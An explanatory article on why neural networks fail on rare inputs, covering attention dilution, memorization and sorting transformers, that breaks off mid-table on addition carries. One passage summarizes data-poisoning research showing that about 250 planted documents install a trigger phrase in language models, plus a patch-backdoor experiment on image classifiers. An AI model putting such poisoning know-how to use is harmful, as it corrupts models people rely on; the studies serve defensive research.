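# How Neural Networks Behave on Rarely Seen Inputs: Positions, Lengths and Unusual Configurations

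## What training leaves unsettled on rarely seen inputs

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters that turns an input, such as an image, a sentence or a board position, into an output. Training sets these parameters. A program runs the network on examples and scores each output with a number called the loss, which is higher for worse outputs. It then computes the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter changes, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this process many thousands of times.

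A trained network produces an output for any input of the right format, including inputs that were rare or absent in training, such as a text longer than any in the training data, an odd ring of stones on a Go board, or a list of numbers that happen to be consecutive. A set of such inputs is a *sparse region* of the training distribution. Networks often do well in sparse regions but sometimes fail badly, and neither result changes the average test score much.

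### How little a rare region weighs

Training lowers the expected loss, the sum over all inputs of each input's loss times its probability:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_x p(x)\,\ell(\theta; x)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $\ell$ for the loss on one input. A region with probability $p$ adds $p$ times its average loss to this sum, so it adds at most $p$ times the worst loss in it. If $p$ is one in a million and the average loss is 10, the region adds 0.00001, which is too little to notice on a training curve. For a language model, a loss of 10 on one word means giving the correct next word a probability of about 1 in 22,000.

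Training also includes few examples from a rare region. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained small networks for 60,000 steps to sort numbers, using 4,096 new examples at each step. Of the roughly 246 million examples in a run, about 246 would come from a region that contains one in a million inputs. One would appear about every 244 steps, and the program would average its gradient with those of the other 4,095 examples in that step. For a one-in-a-billion region, the expected number is about a quarter of an example, and the chance that the whole run includes none is about 78 percent.

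The expected gradient from an input shrinks in proportion to how often that input appears. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, state this for facts in a text corpus and add that updates from common data frequently overwrite the few updates a rare fact gets. *TIDE* (2026) gives a bound for single words or word fragments. A fragment seen once accumulates at most a hundred-thousandth as much squared gradient as one seen about a million times. Most of that gap is due to the ratio of the two counts.

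The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, also matters. Plain gradient descent subtracts a fixed multiple of each gradient. Most language models train with Adam or a relative of it, which divides each parameter's update by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, found that this works against rare words in the layer that produces the output probabilities, even though it scales small gradients up. While a rare word is absent, each step's gradient pushes its predicted probability down slightly, and when the word appears, the gradient pushes the probability up strongly. The running average is largest then, so the optimizer shrinks the upward push most, and it enlarges the downward pushes as the average decays.

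Kar calculated the eventual effect for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, when the word arrives at regular intervals. The predicted probability settles at $\kappa / (2(e^{\kappa/2}-1))$ times the true frequency, where $\kappa$ is the gap between appearances divided by the optimizer's averaging time. With batches of 4,096 and an averaging time of 20 steps, a word with frequency one in a million has a $\kappa$ of about 12 and gets only 1 to 2 percent of the probability it should. Lowering the learning rate doesn't help. At values of $\kappa$ near 12, the bias is larger when the word arrives at random intervals. So rare inputs get a weak gradient to a first approximation, but the optimizer can also bias predictions against them.

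### Never seen, seldom seen, and covered by shared rules

Whether a network fails on a rare input depends on whether training adjusted the parameters that input uses. The input's frequency alone doesn't determine this, because training on other inputs can adjust the same parameters.

Sometimes the parameters a network uses on a rarely seen input have learned nothing from training. Some transformers (the architecture behind today's language models) have a separate learned vector, a list of numbers, for every position in a text. Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, proved that the vectors for positions beyond the longest training sequence get a gradient of exactly zero at every step, because they never enter the computation of the loss. They keep their random starting values, unless the optimizer shrinks all parameters towards zero,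 and either way they hold no information about the task.

Inputs that appear rarely in training do produce a gradient, but it is small and intermittent. Whether 246 exposures are enough depends on how hard the region is to learn and whether the rest of the data pushes the same parameters in other directions.

Some inputs never appear in training but follow a rule shared with inputs that do. Handling them is ordinary generalization, and nearly every sentence a language model reads is such an input. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, defined this precisely using a task on three symbols. One random table combines the first two symbols into a hidden intermediate result, and another combines that result with the third. Two opening pairs with the same intermediate result are interchangeable, but a learner can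 discover this only by seeing both pairs with the same third symbol and the same answer. The *coverage* of a training set is everything reachable from it by swapping pairs shown to be interchangeable in this way. A transformer trained on 10,000 examples over 50 symbols stayed at chance, about 1 in 50, outside the coverage, however long it trained. Inside the coverage, accuracy rose with the number of shared contexts that supported the swap. Chang and colleagues conclude that in real data, a rare combination of familiar parts can nominally count as in-distribution and still have too little supporting evidence in the training data.

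Newer work suggests that models sometimes learn rules less fully than their test results imply. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) chained simple functions (sort, shift, keep only the vowels) and tested transformers on chains absent from training. Models trained only on final outputs seemed to do well. But many of the new chains computed the same overall function as some training chain, and when the test set excluded these, accuracy dropped to near zero. Accuracy also fell steadily as functions appeared in positions, or next to other functions, where they had seldom appeared in training, even for models trained on every intermediate step.

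The training data may fit more than one rule. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, imagine a classifier of cats and dogs whose training photos all happen to have a red top-left pixel. "Answer with the animal" and "answer with the animal, but swap the two if the pixel isn't red" fit those photos equally well, but they give opposite answers for any photo where that pixel is yellow. Which rule the classifier learns depends on the built-in biases of the learning algorithm. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), networks were trained on the same bracket sequences, all of which were consistent with two rules. Some networks learned to accept only properly nested brackets, while others accepted any sequence with as many closing brackets as opening ones.

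### Missing, misapplied and special-case mechanisms

Here, a *mechanism* is the internal computation a network uses to turn a class of inputs into outputs. When an input falls in a sparse region, there are three distinct possibilities.

- A *missing mechanism*: training never shaped any part of the network to handle the input, and the output is arbitrary.
- A *misapplied mechanism*: a computation that works on common inputs runs on the rare one too, where it gives the wrong answer.
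- A *special-case mechanism*: the network has a separate computation that serves only a narrow set of inputs.

If the network has no mechanism for a rare input, its errors should follow no rule and should change with the *seed* (the random starting point of the training run), and the parameters involved should look untrained. If it misapplies a mechanism, its errors are systematic, so someone who knows the rule can predict the wrong answer, and the components that produce that answer also produce right answers on common inputs. If it has a special-case mechanism, the natural check is ablation, which means switching off part of the network to see what breaks. Removing the right small part should destroy performance on the narrow set of inputs and leave nearly everything else unchanged.

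Gatmiry and colleagues give an example of why accuracy can't replace these checks. All of their two-layer sorting networks sorted the training inputs perfectly. When they removed the second attention layer, networks trained from some seeds still sorted without error, while the accuracy of others fell to about zero. The networks that had never relied on that layer were also the ones that failed on runs of consecutive integers, which were so rare in training that measured accuracy had stayed at 100 percent.

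Interventions can mislead, especially on rare inputs. Overwriting part of a network's internal state may push it into a condition that no real input produces. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this on four language models by adding pathways that were inactive on every ordinary test prompt. They then used a popular method to search for the direction responsible for the models' behavior on a pronoun task. When the added pathways were of types visible in single neurons, 81 to 100 percent of the method's successes worked mostly through them. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, such false successes were almost absent (0.8 percent or less). In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 percent of the successes from a restricted version of the search on one task were candidates for false successes. The problem is real, but its size in practice depends on the model and the method.

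An explanation of a network's correct answers may not explain its errors. Interpretability researchers often isolate a *circuit*, a small subnetwork that reproduces a behaviour after they ablate the rest of the network. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) found that, for a standard grammar task in GPT-2, such circuits agreed with the full model on 97.3 to 99.5 percent of the prompts the model got right, but on only 11.4 to 41.7 percent of those it got wrong. An account of what a network does on common inputs therefore needs to be tested separately on the rare inputs where the network fails.

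### Attention, and why length dilutes it

Many of the best-studied sparse regions involve long inputs to transformers, and one piece of arithmetic explains a good deal about them.

A transformer reads text as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, each represented by a vector. Attention is the step that moves information between tokens. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, set it out as follows. The network computes a *query* vector for the token that is collecting information, and a *key* and a *value* vector for every token it can collect from. Multiplying the query with each key gives a score $e_i$. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one,

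$$a_i = \frac{e^{e_i}}{\sum_k e^{e_k}},$$

and the output is the average of the value vectors under these weights. A network runs many such computations, called attention heads, side by side in each layer.

Nothing in this formula refers to order. If a head's scores depend only on which tokens are present, "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" give the same result, since shuffling the tokens only shuffles the terms of the sum. A *positional encoding* fixes this by adding information about where each token stands. (Models that process text strictly from left to right can recover some order without one, because each token sees only those before it.)

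Now suppose that a head has to pick out one target among $n$ tokens, and that the target's score beats each of the $n-1$ others by the same margin $m$. Divide the top and bottom of the softmax by the target's term. The target contributes 1 and every competitor contributes $e^{-m}$, so the target's weight is

$$a = \frac{1}{1 + (n-1)\,e^{-m}}.$$

With $m = 5$, each competitor gets 0.0067 times the target's weight. At $n = 16$, the fifteen competitors together get 0.10 times the target's weight, which leaves the target with a weight of 0.91. At $n = 1{,}000$, they get 6.7 times the target's weight, and the target's weight falls to 0.13. The head still gives the target the highest score by the same margin, but most of the average now comes from irrelevant tokens, an effect called *attention dilution*. Keeping the target's weight at 0.91 would require raising the margin from 5 to about 9.2, and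 training on 16 tokens creates almost no pressure to do that.

Singh and colleagues prove that in the general case, where margins differ, putting the smallest margin into the formula gives a lower bound on the target's weight, and that this weight strictly decreases as the sequence grows. In their one-layer networks with a relative-distance encoding, trained on lengths of 8 to 16, accuracy fell from 1.00 at length 12 to 0.83 at length 48, even though the head still picked the right position throughout. Veličković and colleagues prove that in any transformer with a fixed vocabulary and ordinary softmax attention, the weight on every token approaches zero as the input grows without bound.

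A margin of 5 is close to the maximum for an average attention head in two of Google's Gemma models. Veličković and colleagues fed the models about 4,000 tokens of program code and measured the spread between the highest and lowest score in each head, which is the upper limit on its margin. The spread averaged 5.7 in the smaller model and 5.8 in the larger. A head with a spread of 5.7 can put at most about 7 percent of its weight on one token out of 4,000. But the widest spread in the smaller model was 14.8, enough to keep half the weight on a target against more than two million competitors. The effect of dilution therefore depends on which heads the network uses for the task, and a network with a few very sharp heads can avoid the problem until inputs are much longer. Dilution also doesn't necessarily cause an error straight away, because later layers may still recover the answer from a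 faint signal.

In the terms above, dilution is a misapplied mechanism. The network runs the computation it learned in training, but the computation's margin is too small for the input.

### Storing scarce data case by case

Special-case mechanisms have been studied experimentally for longer. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (January 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, Henighan, Carter and colleagues trained a toy network on training sets of different sizes and examined what it stored. Each input had 10,000 features, nearly all of them zero in any one example, and the network had to compress the input into two dimensions and then reconstruct it. Earlier work had shown that networks can represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called *superposition*. With a small training set, the network gave each training example its own direction, evenly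 spaced around a circle, while the features showed no clear pattern. With about 5,000 examples or more, it represented five features as a pentagon and mostly ignored the rest. Between these two ranges, its loss on new data rose before it fell as the training set grew.

Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, reproduced the three regimes, although in his runs the last one began at about 20,000 examples and neither side could explain why. He also found that general features appeared once each feature had occurred roughly ten times in the training set. That number comes from a very small model, and the pattern was already less tidy with more dimensions, so it can't be assumed to hold for larger models. A more suggestive result is that when one item appeared five times in a set of 30,000, the network represented it at a corner of the pentagon in place of one of the general features.

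In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added a meaningless pattern, such as a small square or faint noise, to a few training images of one class. They then counted how many test images the network gave a clearly higher probability of belonging to that class when the pattern was added. With the strongest noise pattern, altering one to three of the 50,000 or 60,000 training images was enough to raise that count markedly. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed, so a standard test would not have revealed the effect.

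This is surprising because three images in 60,000 contribute almost nothing to the expected loss. The most likely explanation is that a small gradient matters if nothing opposes it, and no other image in the set used those pixels in that way. Later work on language models fits this explanation. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) examines text that the Pythia models can reproduce word for word. When a passage occurred many times in the training data, updates from other data repeatedly weakened the model's memory of it, and further repetitions restored it. When a memorized passage occurred five times or fewer, the other updates on average moved the parameters in directions that didn't affect it. Switching off a small set of influential parameters removed memorized text from the finished models, as one would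 expect if that text were stored as special cases.

The number of relevant training examples also seems to matter more than their share of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They found that about 250 planted documents taught every model to respond to a trigger phrase with gibberish, while 100 were too few for any of them. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text.

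Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, took 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, put a white patch in the corner and labelled them all as 7. A network trained on these and on correctly labelled images of other digits classified patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7 only 9.8 percent of the time. Adding 9,000 clean, correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 raised that to 60.5 percent. They argue that without the clean images, the network can associate the label 7 with the digits 0 to 4 as well as with the patch, while adding them leaves only the patch to predict the label. If that's right, whether a network learns a special case for a rare input depends on which explanations the common data rule out, as well as on how often the rare input occurs.

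Networks can memorize common or typical items before rare ones. In *Memory Dial* (2026), language models memorized frequent sequences more readily than rare ones at every setting of a control that strengthened memorization. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) found a similar order in diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. Trained on artificial data built from a hierarchy of rules, they reproduced the most typical training items before the unusual ones, even though every item occurred exactly once. Networks can also learn rare features at the same time as common ones. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) describes a theoretical model in which a network without superposition learns features in order of frequency and learns only about 400 of 1,024, leaving out the rare ones, while a network with superposition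 learns all of them in parallel. When a network does fit something rare and isolated, it can still do so with a computation that serves little else.

### What it takes for rarity to explain a failure

Almost any input that causes a failure looks rare in some respect once somebody has found it. Three things must hold before we can say that a network failed *because* an input was rare, and that the failure is worth worrying about.

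Someone must be able to name the region from the training distribution or procedure before looking at the network's errors. Positions beyond the longest training sequence are one such region. This rules out defining the region afterwards as whatever inputs broke the network.

The network must also fail more often in the region than on common inputs matched for length, difficulty and anything else that affects the error rate. Long inputs are harder for reasons unrelated to rarity, so a list of 16 consecutive numbers should be compared with a random list of 16 numbers, not a list of four.

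Finally, a failure in a rare region is exploitable only if someone can reach the region on purpose. A theorem by Aaronson and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much more training data is then needed to guarantee a given error rate in use. The number of examples grows in inverse proportion to the smallest ratio of an event's probability in training to its probability in use. An opponent who can steer every game or prompt into a one-in-a-million region raises that region's probability in use to one. The ratio is then at most one in a million, so the guarantee requires at least a million times as many examples.

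## Sorting networks that fail on consecutive numbers

Sorting is a good task for studying rare inputs because anyone can check the answers and calculate exactly how probable each input was in training. Gatmiry and colleagues studied networks that sorted every training list correctly but in some cases failed on consecutive integers. They also worked out much of what happens inside these networks.

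Each input is a list of 16 different whole numbers, drawn at random from a range such as 1 to 256 and followed by a separator. The network then writes the numbers from smallest to largest, one at a time. If it has just written 40, it must find the smallest number in the list that is larger than 40. The *gap* is the difference between one number and the next in sorted order.

The network is a two-layer transformer. Each layer has one attention head followed by a small feed-forward network that processes each token separately. The transformer has no positional encoding. The sorted order doesn't depend on where each number stood in the list, and if the network relied on absolute positions, longer lists would put numbers in positions it wasn't trained on. In principle one layer is enough for this task, so the second is spare capacity.

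### Two solutions with the same score

Every training step used new random lists, so training accuracy also measures accuracy on unseen lists of the same length. All the networks reached 100 percent accuracy early, and training continued until the loss was close to zero. Gatmiry and colleagues kept the order of the data the same and changed only the random starting weights.

Their ablation test from the previous section splits these networks cleanly into two types. A network is *single-stage* if it can sort without the second attention layer and *two-stage* if it can't. No network could sort without the first attention layer.

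On lists longer than 16, the two-stage networks stayed almost perfect up to a list containing every number in the range. The single-stage networks got worse as the lists grew.

### How a single-stage network sorts

Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, analyzed an even simpler sorting network, with one layer and no feed-forward networks. One computation found the next number by giving the highest attention score to the smallest number above the current one, and another copied the number that received the attention by making it the most likely output.

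A single-stage network does something similar but less precisely. Suppose it has just written 40 and the next numbers in the list are 57, 61 and 90. Attention usually gives the most weight to 57, but also some to 61 and perhaps to 90. Gatmiry and colleagues call the numbers that receive non-trivial weight the *candidate set*. They found that, at the training length, an average of about 3.6 numbers had a weight above 0.04. The attention layer therefore passes on a blend of several numbers. The network gives the right answer even when the largest weight falls on a wrong candidate, so a later part must pick the right number out of the blend. Gatmiry and colleagues hypothesize that the two feed-forward networks and the output layer do this.

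Candidates for the next output are much harder to separate when they are consecutive, such as 41, 42 and 43. Gatmiry and colleagues suspect that a single attention layer struggles to tell such values apart. If so, its wrong answers should be close to the right number. *Neural Execution Engines* (Yan, Swersky and colleagues, 2020) had already reported this pattern in sorting transformers of a different design. Most errors were small, and the networks confused pairs such as 53 and 54. A standard transformer trained on lists of up to eight numbers sorted fewer than 10 percent of 100-number lists, and its attention became blurred after about the eighth output. Gatmiry and colleagues connect the problems with long lists and close values, because longer lists from the same range contain more numbers that are close together.

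So the fault looks like a misapplied mechanism. The network runs its usual search on a crowded list, and the search isn't precise enough.

### What the second layer adds

In two-stage networks, the first layer mostly handles small gaps and the second handles large ones. Gatmiry and colleagues found evidence for this in the first layer's attention, which moves away from the unsorted list as the gap grows, towards the separator and numbers already written, neither of which can supply the answer. They also found that with the second attention layer switched off, most two-stage networks still predicted the next number perfectly when the gap was 1, although these networks could no longer sort ordinary lists.

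Another experiment forced attention onto a chosen number to test whether the network would then write that number. It used 23 two-stage networks, with lists of 32 numbers from a range of 512. The first-layer intervention changed only the path that bypasses the second attention layer. At a gap of 1, intervening on either layer could change the output, though the size of the effect differed widely between seeds. In about 20 percent of cases, each intervention worked on its own for the same input. By a gap of 20, the first layer's direct influence was close to zero, while forcing the second layer's attention worked nearly every time.

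The division between the layers isn't exact. A minority of seeds needed the second layer even at a gap of 1. With the second attention layer off, accuracy at this gap was also near chance when the current number was small, and close to 100 percent only when it was above about 250. It is unclear why the first layer handles small gaps well only in part of the range.

At medium gaps the layers seem to cooperate. The second layer's attention goes mainly to the correct next number about 99.5 percent of the time, against about 86 percent for the first. The proposed explanation is a hint, which works roughly like this:

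1. The first layer looks for numbers a little above the current one and finds, say, 61 when the current number is 40.
2. Its feed-forward network passes this information to the second layer as an upper bound.
3. The second layer searches only between 40 and 61 and finds 57.

To test this, the authors wrote the second layer's attention score as a function of four numbers,

$$s(z, x, t, y) = q(z, x)^\top k(t, y).$$

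Here $z$ is the current number and $t$ is a number the second layer might attend to. In the first layer, the position of $z$ attended to $x$ and the position of $t$ attended to $y$. Changing $y$ made almost no difference, but changing $x$ moved a band of high scores that covered the interval from $z$ to $x$. With $z$ fixed at 250, the number that got the most attention usually lay between 250 and $x$ and rose with $x$, but levelled off at about 300. The pattern did not hold when $x$ was very close to 250, a small-gap case that the first layer can often handle directly.

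With the hint, the second layer only has to rank the numbers inside a narrow window correctly, instead of all the numbers in the range. There is fairly strong evidence that the hint reaches the second layer through the first feed-forward network. When the second attention layer received only that network's output, whole-list accuracy fell by at most 0.05 percent in 13 two-stage networks. This count excludes two other networks, both with a range of 1,024, because their second layers used additional information.

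Smaller candidate sets also help limit attention dilution on long lists. At the training length, each attention layer of a two-stage network has about 1.5 candidates. At eight times that length, its first layer has 3.1, compared with 8.7 in a single-stage network. The second layer's set grows faster than the first layer's, reaching about 6 at 16 times the training length, but at that length most gaps are small and the first layer matters more.

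### Why random tests miss the fault

Single-stage networks fail to sort 16 consecutive numbers in shuffled order, even though the list is no longer than those in training. They sort random lists of the same length perfectly, so length alone can't explain the failure.

There are 241 ways to choose 16 consecutive numbers from 1 to 256, out of about $10^{25}$ possible sets of 16, so a random draw has a probability of about 2 in $10^{23}$ of being consecutive. The chance that roughly 246 million training lists include such a set is still only about 6 in $10^{15}$, and no practical number of random tests would find one either. But anyone who can choose the input can enter one, such as the numbers from 1 to 16.

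Single small gaps are fairly common in training. If a list has $K$ numbers from a range of $N$, the mean gap is $(N+1)/(K+1)$, and the expected share of gaps equal to 1 is $K/N$. For 16 numbers from 256, that is one gap in 16, or nearly one per list. Many small gaps together are rare. About one list in 19 contains three consecutive numbers, but a run of eight would occur only about twice in all of training.

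| Numbers in the list (range of 256) | Mean gap | Share of gaps equal to 1 | Chance that the whole list is consecutive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.1 | 6% | 2 in 10²³ |
| 32 | 7.8 | 13% | 4 in 10³⁹ |
| 64 | 4.0 | 25% | 1 in 10⁵⁹ |
| 128 | 2.0 | 50% | 2 in 10⁷⁴ |
| 256 | 1.0 | 100% | certain |

Consecutive numbers, which are rare in short lists, therefore become common in longer ones. At length 128, half of all gaps are 1, and at length 256, the only possible set of numbers is entirely consecutive. This accounts for much of the single-stage networks' errors on longer lists.

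Another experiment separates the rarity of consecutive numbers from the difficulty of sorting them. Gatmiry and colleagues trained networks on lists of different lengths, all with a range of 256. Single-stage networks trained on 32 numbers predicted 89 percent of the positions correctly in a fully consecutive list of 32. (If the errors were independent, only about 3 percent of such lists would be entirely right.) Networks trained on 64 numbers scored 100 percent on a fully consecutive list of 64. One attention layer can evidently sort consecutive numbers if its training data contains enough small gaps.

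A fully consecutive list is far less probable at length 64 than at length 16, yet the networks trained at length 64 handle it. The probability of a complete input can therefore be a poor predictor of whether a network will handle it. The frequency of the input's parts matters more here, as it did for rare combinations of familiar symbols in the previous section.

Long training lists create the opposite weakness, because they contain few large gaps. On test lists with a single wide gap, every network of either type worked up to some gap size and then failed abruptly. That limit shrank as the training lists got longer, though two-stage networks usually handled larger gaps than single-stage ones trained at the same length. Two-stage networks also need enough small gaps in their training lists. All those trained on lists of 16 or more numbers generalized essentially perfectly to the longest lists,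 but none trained on shorter lists did. Among those trained on just four numbers, accuracy at length 256 correlated at 0.77 with how much attention the first layer gave to the list at gaps of 1, which supports the idea that two-stage networks can sort long lists because of how this layer handles small gaps.

Urdshals and Urdshals found a similar link between frequency and error in their one-layer sorter, which had two heads and sorted 10 numbers between 0 and 50. They divided its table of attention scores into regions and measured how often each was used and the loss there. The three most used regions each covered 27 to 30 percent of predictions and had losses of 0.031 to 0.037. Three regions needed only for large gaps each covered 0.24 to 0.41 percent and had losses of 0.30 to 0.62. In one of these, the scores sloped the wrong way on average, favouring larger numbers over smaller ones. Together,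 these three regions made up 0.9 percent of predictions and roughly an eighth of the total loss, so the average loss was still low.

Tests can catch more errors if they deliberately include inputs suspected of causing them. Yan and colleagues made 40 percent of their test set from numbers with small differences after seeing where the errors fell. In a write-up from a 2023 machine-learning bootcamp, Qi and Zhong describe tiny sorting networks whose input lists could contain repeated numbers. One trained on uniformly random lists did badly on crowded ones, such as five zeros and five ones, so they included more of these in the training data. A network trained on the new mix scored 100 percent on its initial tests but failed on two of a million further lists from the same mix. For one of them, a zero and seven nines, it wrote a 5 that wasn't in the list.

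A proof can cover every input without sampling any. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers that find the largest number in a list, for 151 seeds and four list lengths. A better understanding of the mechanism gave tighter bounds, but small errors without evident structure added up and made it hard to keep proofs short. A lower bound on average accuracy rules out a rare failure only if that failure would bring accuracy below the bound.

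### Choosing the solution before training

A network's starting weights determine which solution it learns, and a small change in their size can change the outcome. Gatmiry and colleagues trained 100 networks per condition, each from a different random seed, on 16 numbers from a range of 128. When the *initialization scale*, the typical size of the random starting weights, was 0.010 in both layers, 26 percent of networks became two-stage. Raising the second layer's scale to 0.013 increased this to 100 percent, while raising only the first layer's to 0.012 reduced it to zero. The networks mostly generalized as their type would suggest, but making the second layer's starting weights too large hurt some of them. The worst of these relied too heavily on the second layer, divided the work less by gap size and did worse on long lists.

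The authors suggest that larger starting weights give a layer larger gradients, so it develops first. If the first layer solves the task early, there is little pressure on the second to learn anything. This is consistent with the single-stage networks, in which the second attention layer almost never attends to the number the network writes next.

The steering result is solid, but this explanation for it is still a guess, and theory for simpler networks complicates it. In *Get rich quick*, Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024) studied a network that multiplies its input by one set of weights $w$ and then by another weight $a$. The gradient for $w$ contains $a$ as a factor, so a larger later layer speeds up learning in the earlier one. Applied directly to the sorters, this would predict faster learning in the wrong layer. But a transformer layer can also affect the output without going through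 the next layer, and the weight matrices inside an attention layer multiply each other, so making them all larger can increase that layer's own gradients.

Changing both layers together has less predictable effects. At very small scales about half the sorters were two-stage, at very large scales nearly all were single-stage, and in between the proportion moved up and down. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, found a clearer pattern in a different task. They trained transformers to apply two arithmetic operations in a row, except that "subtract 2, then subtract 8" had to give $x-6$ instead of $x-10$. They then tested the reverse order, which they had left out of training. Networks with small starting weights combined the operations correctly and answered $x-10$, while those with larger ones copied the exception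 and answered $x-6$.

Task difficulty also affects whether a network sorts in one stage or two. With a range of 64 numbers, nearly all of the networks were single-stage, and with 512 most were two-stage. Giving each token a longer vector had the opposite effect: at a range of 256, every network with vectors of length 32 was two-stage, and none with length 80 was. Networks seem to learn to use the second layer when the task is hard to do with one.

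### More heads, more layers

The failure on long lists depends on each layer having a single attention head. When Gatmiry and colleagues gave each layer two heads, in a setting where every network turned out single-stage, all the networks generalized to long lists. One-layer networks with two heads did too. A second head in the same layer can therefore prevent the failure, as a second layer can. This is a reason not to expect this fault in large language models, whose layers have many heads.

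Adding layers doesn't fix the failure if the trained network doesn't use them. Among networks with four layers and one head per layer, those that relied only on the first layer still failed on long lists, while those that used two or more succeeded. When all four layers started at the same scale, none of 50 networks relied on the first layer alone. Halving the starting scale of the other three layers produced 14 that did. The deeper networks showed no neat division by gap size, and their candidate sets didn't shrink from layer to layer, so the explanation for the two-layer networks may not apply to them.

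It is not yet known whether larger models trained on natural text also split into distinct solutions, but some evidence suggests that their random seeds lead to differences that the loss doesn't reveal. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small transformers on statements about the relative positions of cities, and then on a new task about angles between them. The new training examples never mixed cities in the Americas with cities elsewhere, but the test did. Final losses in the first stage were within 5 percent of each other, while accuracy on the test ranged from 7 to 50 percent. Only two of the 27 networks with the lowest losses were among the 15 best at the new task.

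Yang and Park also worked with Pythia language models that differed only in their random seed. In the 160-million-parameter models, training a weak model to match the internal representations of a stronger one raised its accuracy on unfamiliar two-step questions from 0.256 to 0.403, against a control that matched the weak model to itself. So the seed can affect how a real language model generalizes, although this doesn't show that such models learn two separate algorithms.

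### When the simpler solution wins

Networks that used more layers generalized better in sorting, but Gatmiry and colleagues found the reverse when they trained the same architecture to find the smallest number in a list. These lists had 16 numbers from 1 to 4,096, with repeats allowed. Both types of solution did well at the training length, but single-stage networks did better on longer lists.

The two types fail on different inputs. Two-stage networks get worse when many numbers lie close to the minimum. Single-stage networks cope better with those but worse with some lists that contain duplicates. The authors' explanation for the duplicates is that copies of a competing number add up. If the minimum has an attention score of $a_1$ and $n$ copies of the second-smallest number each have a score of $a_2$, the minimum gets more total weight only if

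$$a_1 - a_2 > \log n.$$

With ten copies, the minimum needs a lead of about 2.3. An extra layer may help to produce such a lead.

Longer lists have more numbers close to the minimum, so the two-stage networks more often receive inputs they handle badly. Lists with many copies of the same competitor stay rare up to much greater lengths, since any given value appears only 0.03 times on average in a random list of 128 numbers. A solution generalizes to longer lists if the inputs it handles badly stay rare at those lengths, whichever layers it uses.

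In a third task, the network received eight coin denominations and a target amount, and had to repeatedly subtract the largest coin that fit, writing down the amount left each time. This resembles sorting because each step requires finding the nearest number below the current one. Networks that relied more on the second layer again tended to generalize better to larger sets of coins, but this link was weaker, and the networks formed a continuous range instead of two groups.

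These results bear on *simplicity bias*, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions over complex ones. A common expectation is that simpler solutions also generalize better. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give a reason why this should hold only sometimes. They treat a learner as choosing the solution $p$ with the lowest total cost

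$$L(p) + n\,D(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the length of the shortest description of the solution, $n$ is the number of training examples and $D(p)$ is the average extra cost of its prediction errors. With little data, a simple but unreliable clue can win, such as the background of a photo of a bird. With more data, a more complex and accurate solution becomes worth its cost. But that solution may depend on details peculiar to the training data, in which case a preference for simplicity would have helped.

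In the sorting task, both solutions have almost no error on the training distribution, so $D(p)$ barely distinguishes them. Training does not always find single-stage solutions, but this theory would predict that it does if they were always simpler. Using one layer may not make a solution simpler, either. A single-stage network needs one set of attention scores that precisely ranks every number in the range, while a two-stage network can divide the ranking between its stages. The two-stage scores are smoother within their search windows.

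Urdshals and Urdshals measured simplicity differently, by how far the weights can move from their trained values before the loss rises noticeably. By that measure, their network trained on crowded lists learned a simpler solution than the one trained on ordinary random lists. It also did considerably worse on random lists than the network trained on random lists did on crowded ones.

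## Addition and long chains of carries

Long chains of carries are rare in addition and easy to identify in advance. When two digits sum to 9, a carry from the right turns the 9 into a 0 and moves on to the next place. In 99,999 + 1, one carry passes through the whole number. Such a *cascade* makes the first digit of the answer depend on the last digits of the numbers being added, but language models normally write the first digit first.

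With random digits, 45 of the 100 possible pairs sum to 10 or more and so produce a carry by themselves, while 10 pairs sum to exactly 9. The chance that a carry starts at a given place and crosses at least $k$ pairs that sum to 9 is therefore

$$0.45 \times 10^{-k}.$$

That is 4.5 percent for one 9 but only about 1 in 22,000 for four.

Programmers can take advantage of this rarity. *Leveraging SIMD for Accelerating Large-number Arithmetic* (2026) describes a routine that splits very large numbers into blocks, adds the blocks in parallel and handles the occasional cascade with separate, slower code. A network trained on random sums has to learn either a similar special case or a general method that covers cascades, and its training data contains few examples of them.

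### A one-layer model that loses the carry

The sum 555 + 446 = 1001 shows what can go wrong. The last column of the table shows the result of only two operations: adding each pair of digits and keeping the last digit of the sum, then adding 1 if the pair immediately to the right sums to 10 or more.

| Place | Pair | Sum of the pair | Correct digit | Digit from pair sums and single carries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
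| Units | 5 + 6 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Tens | 5 + 4 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
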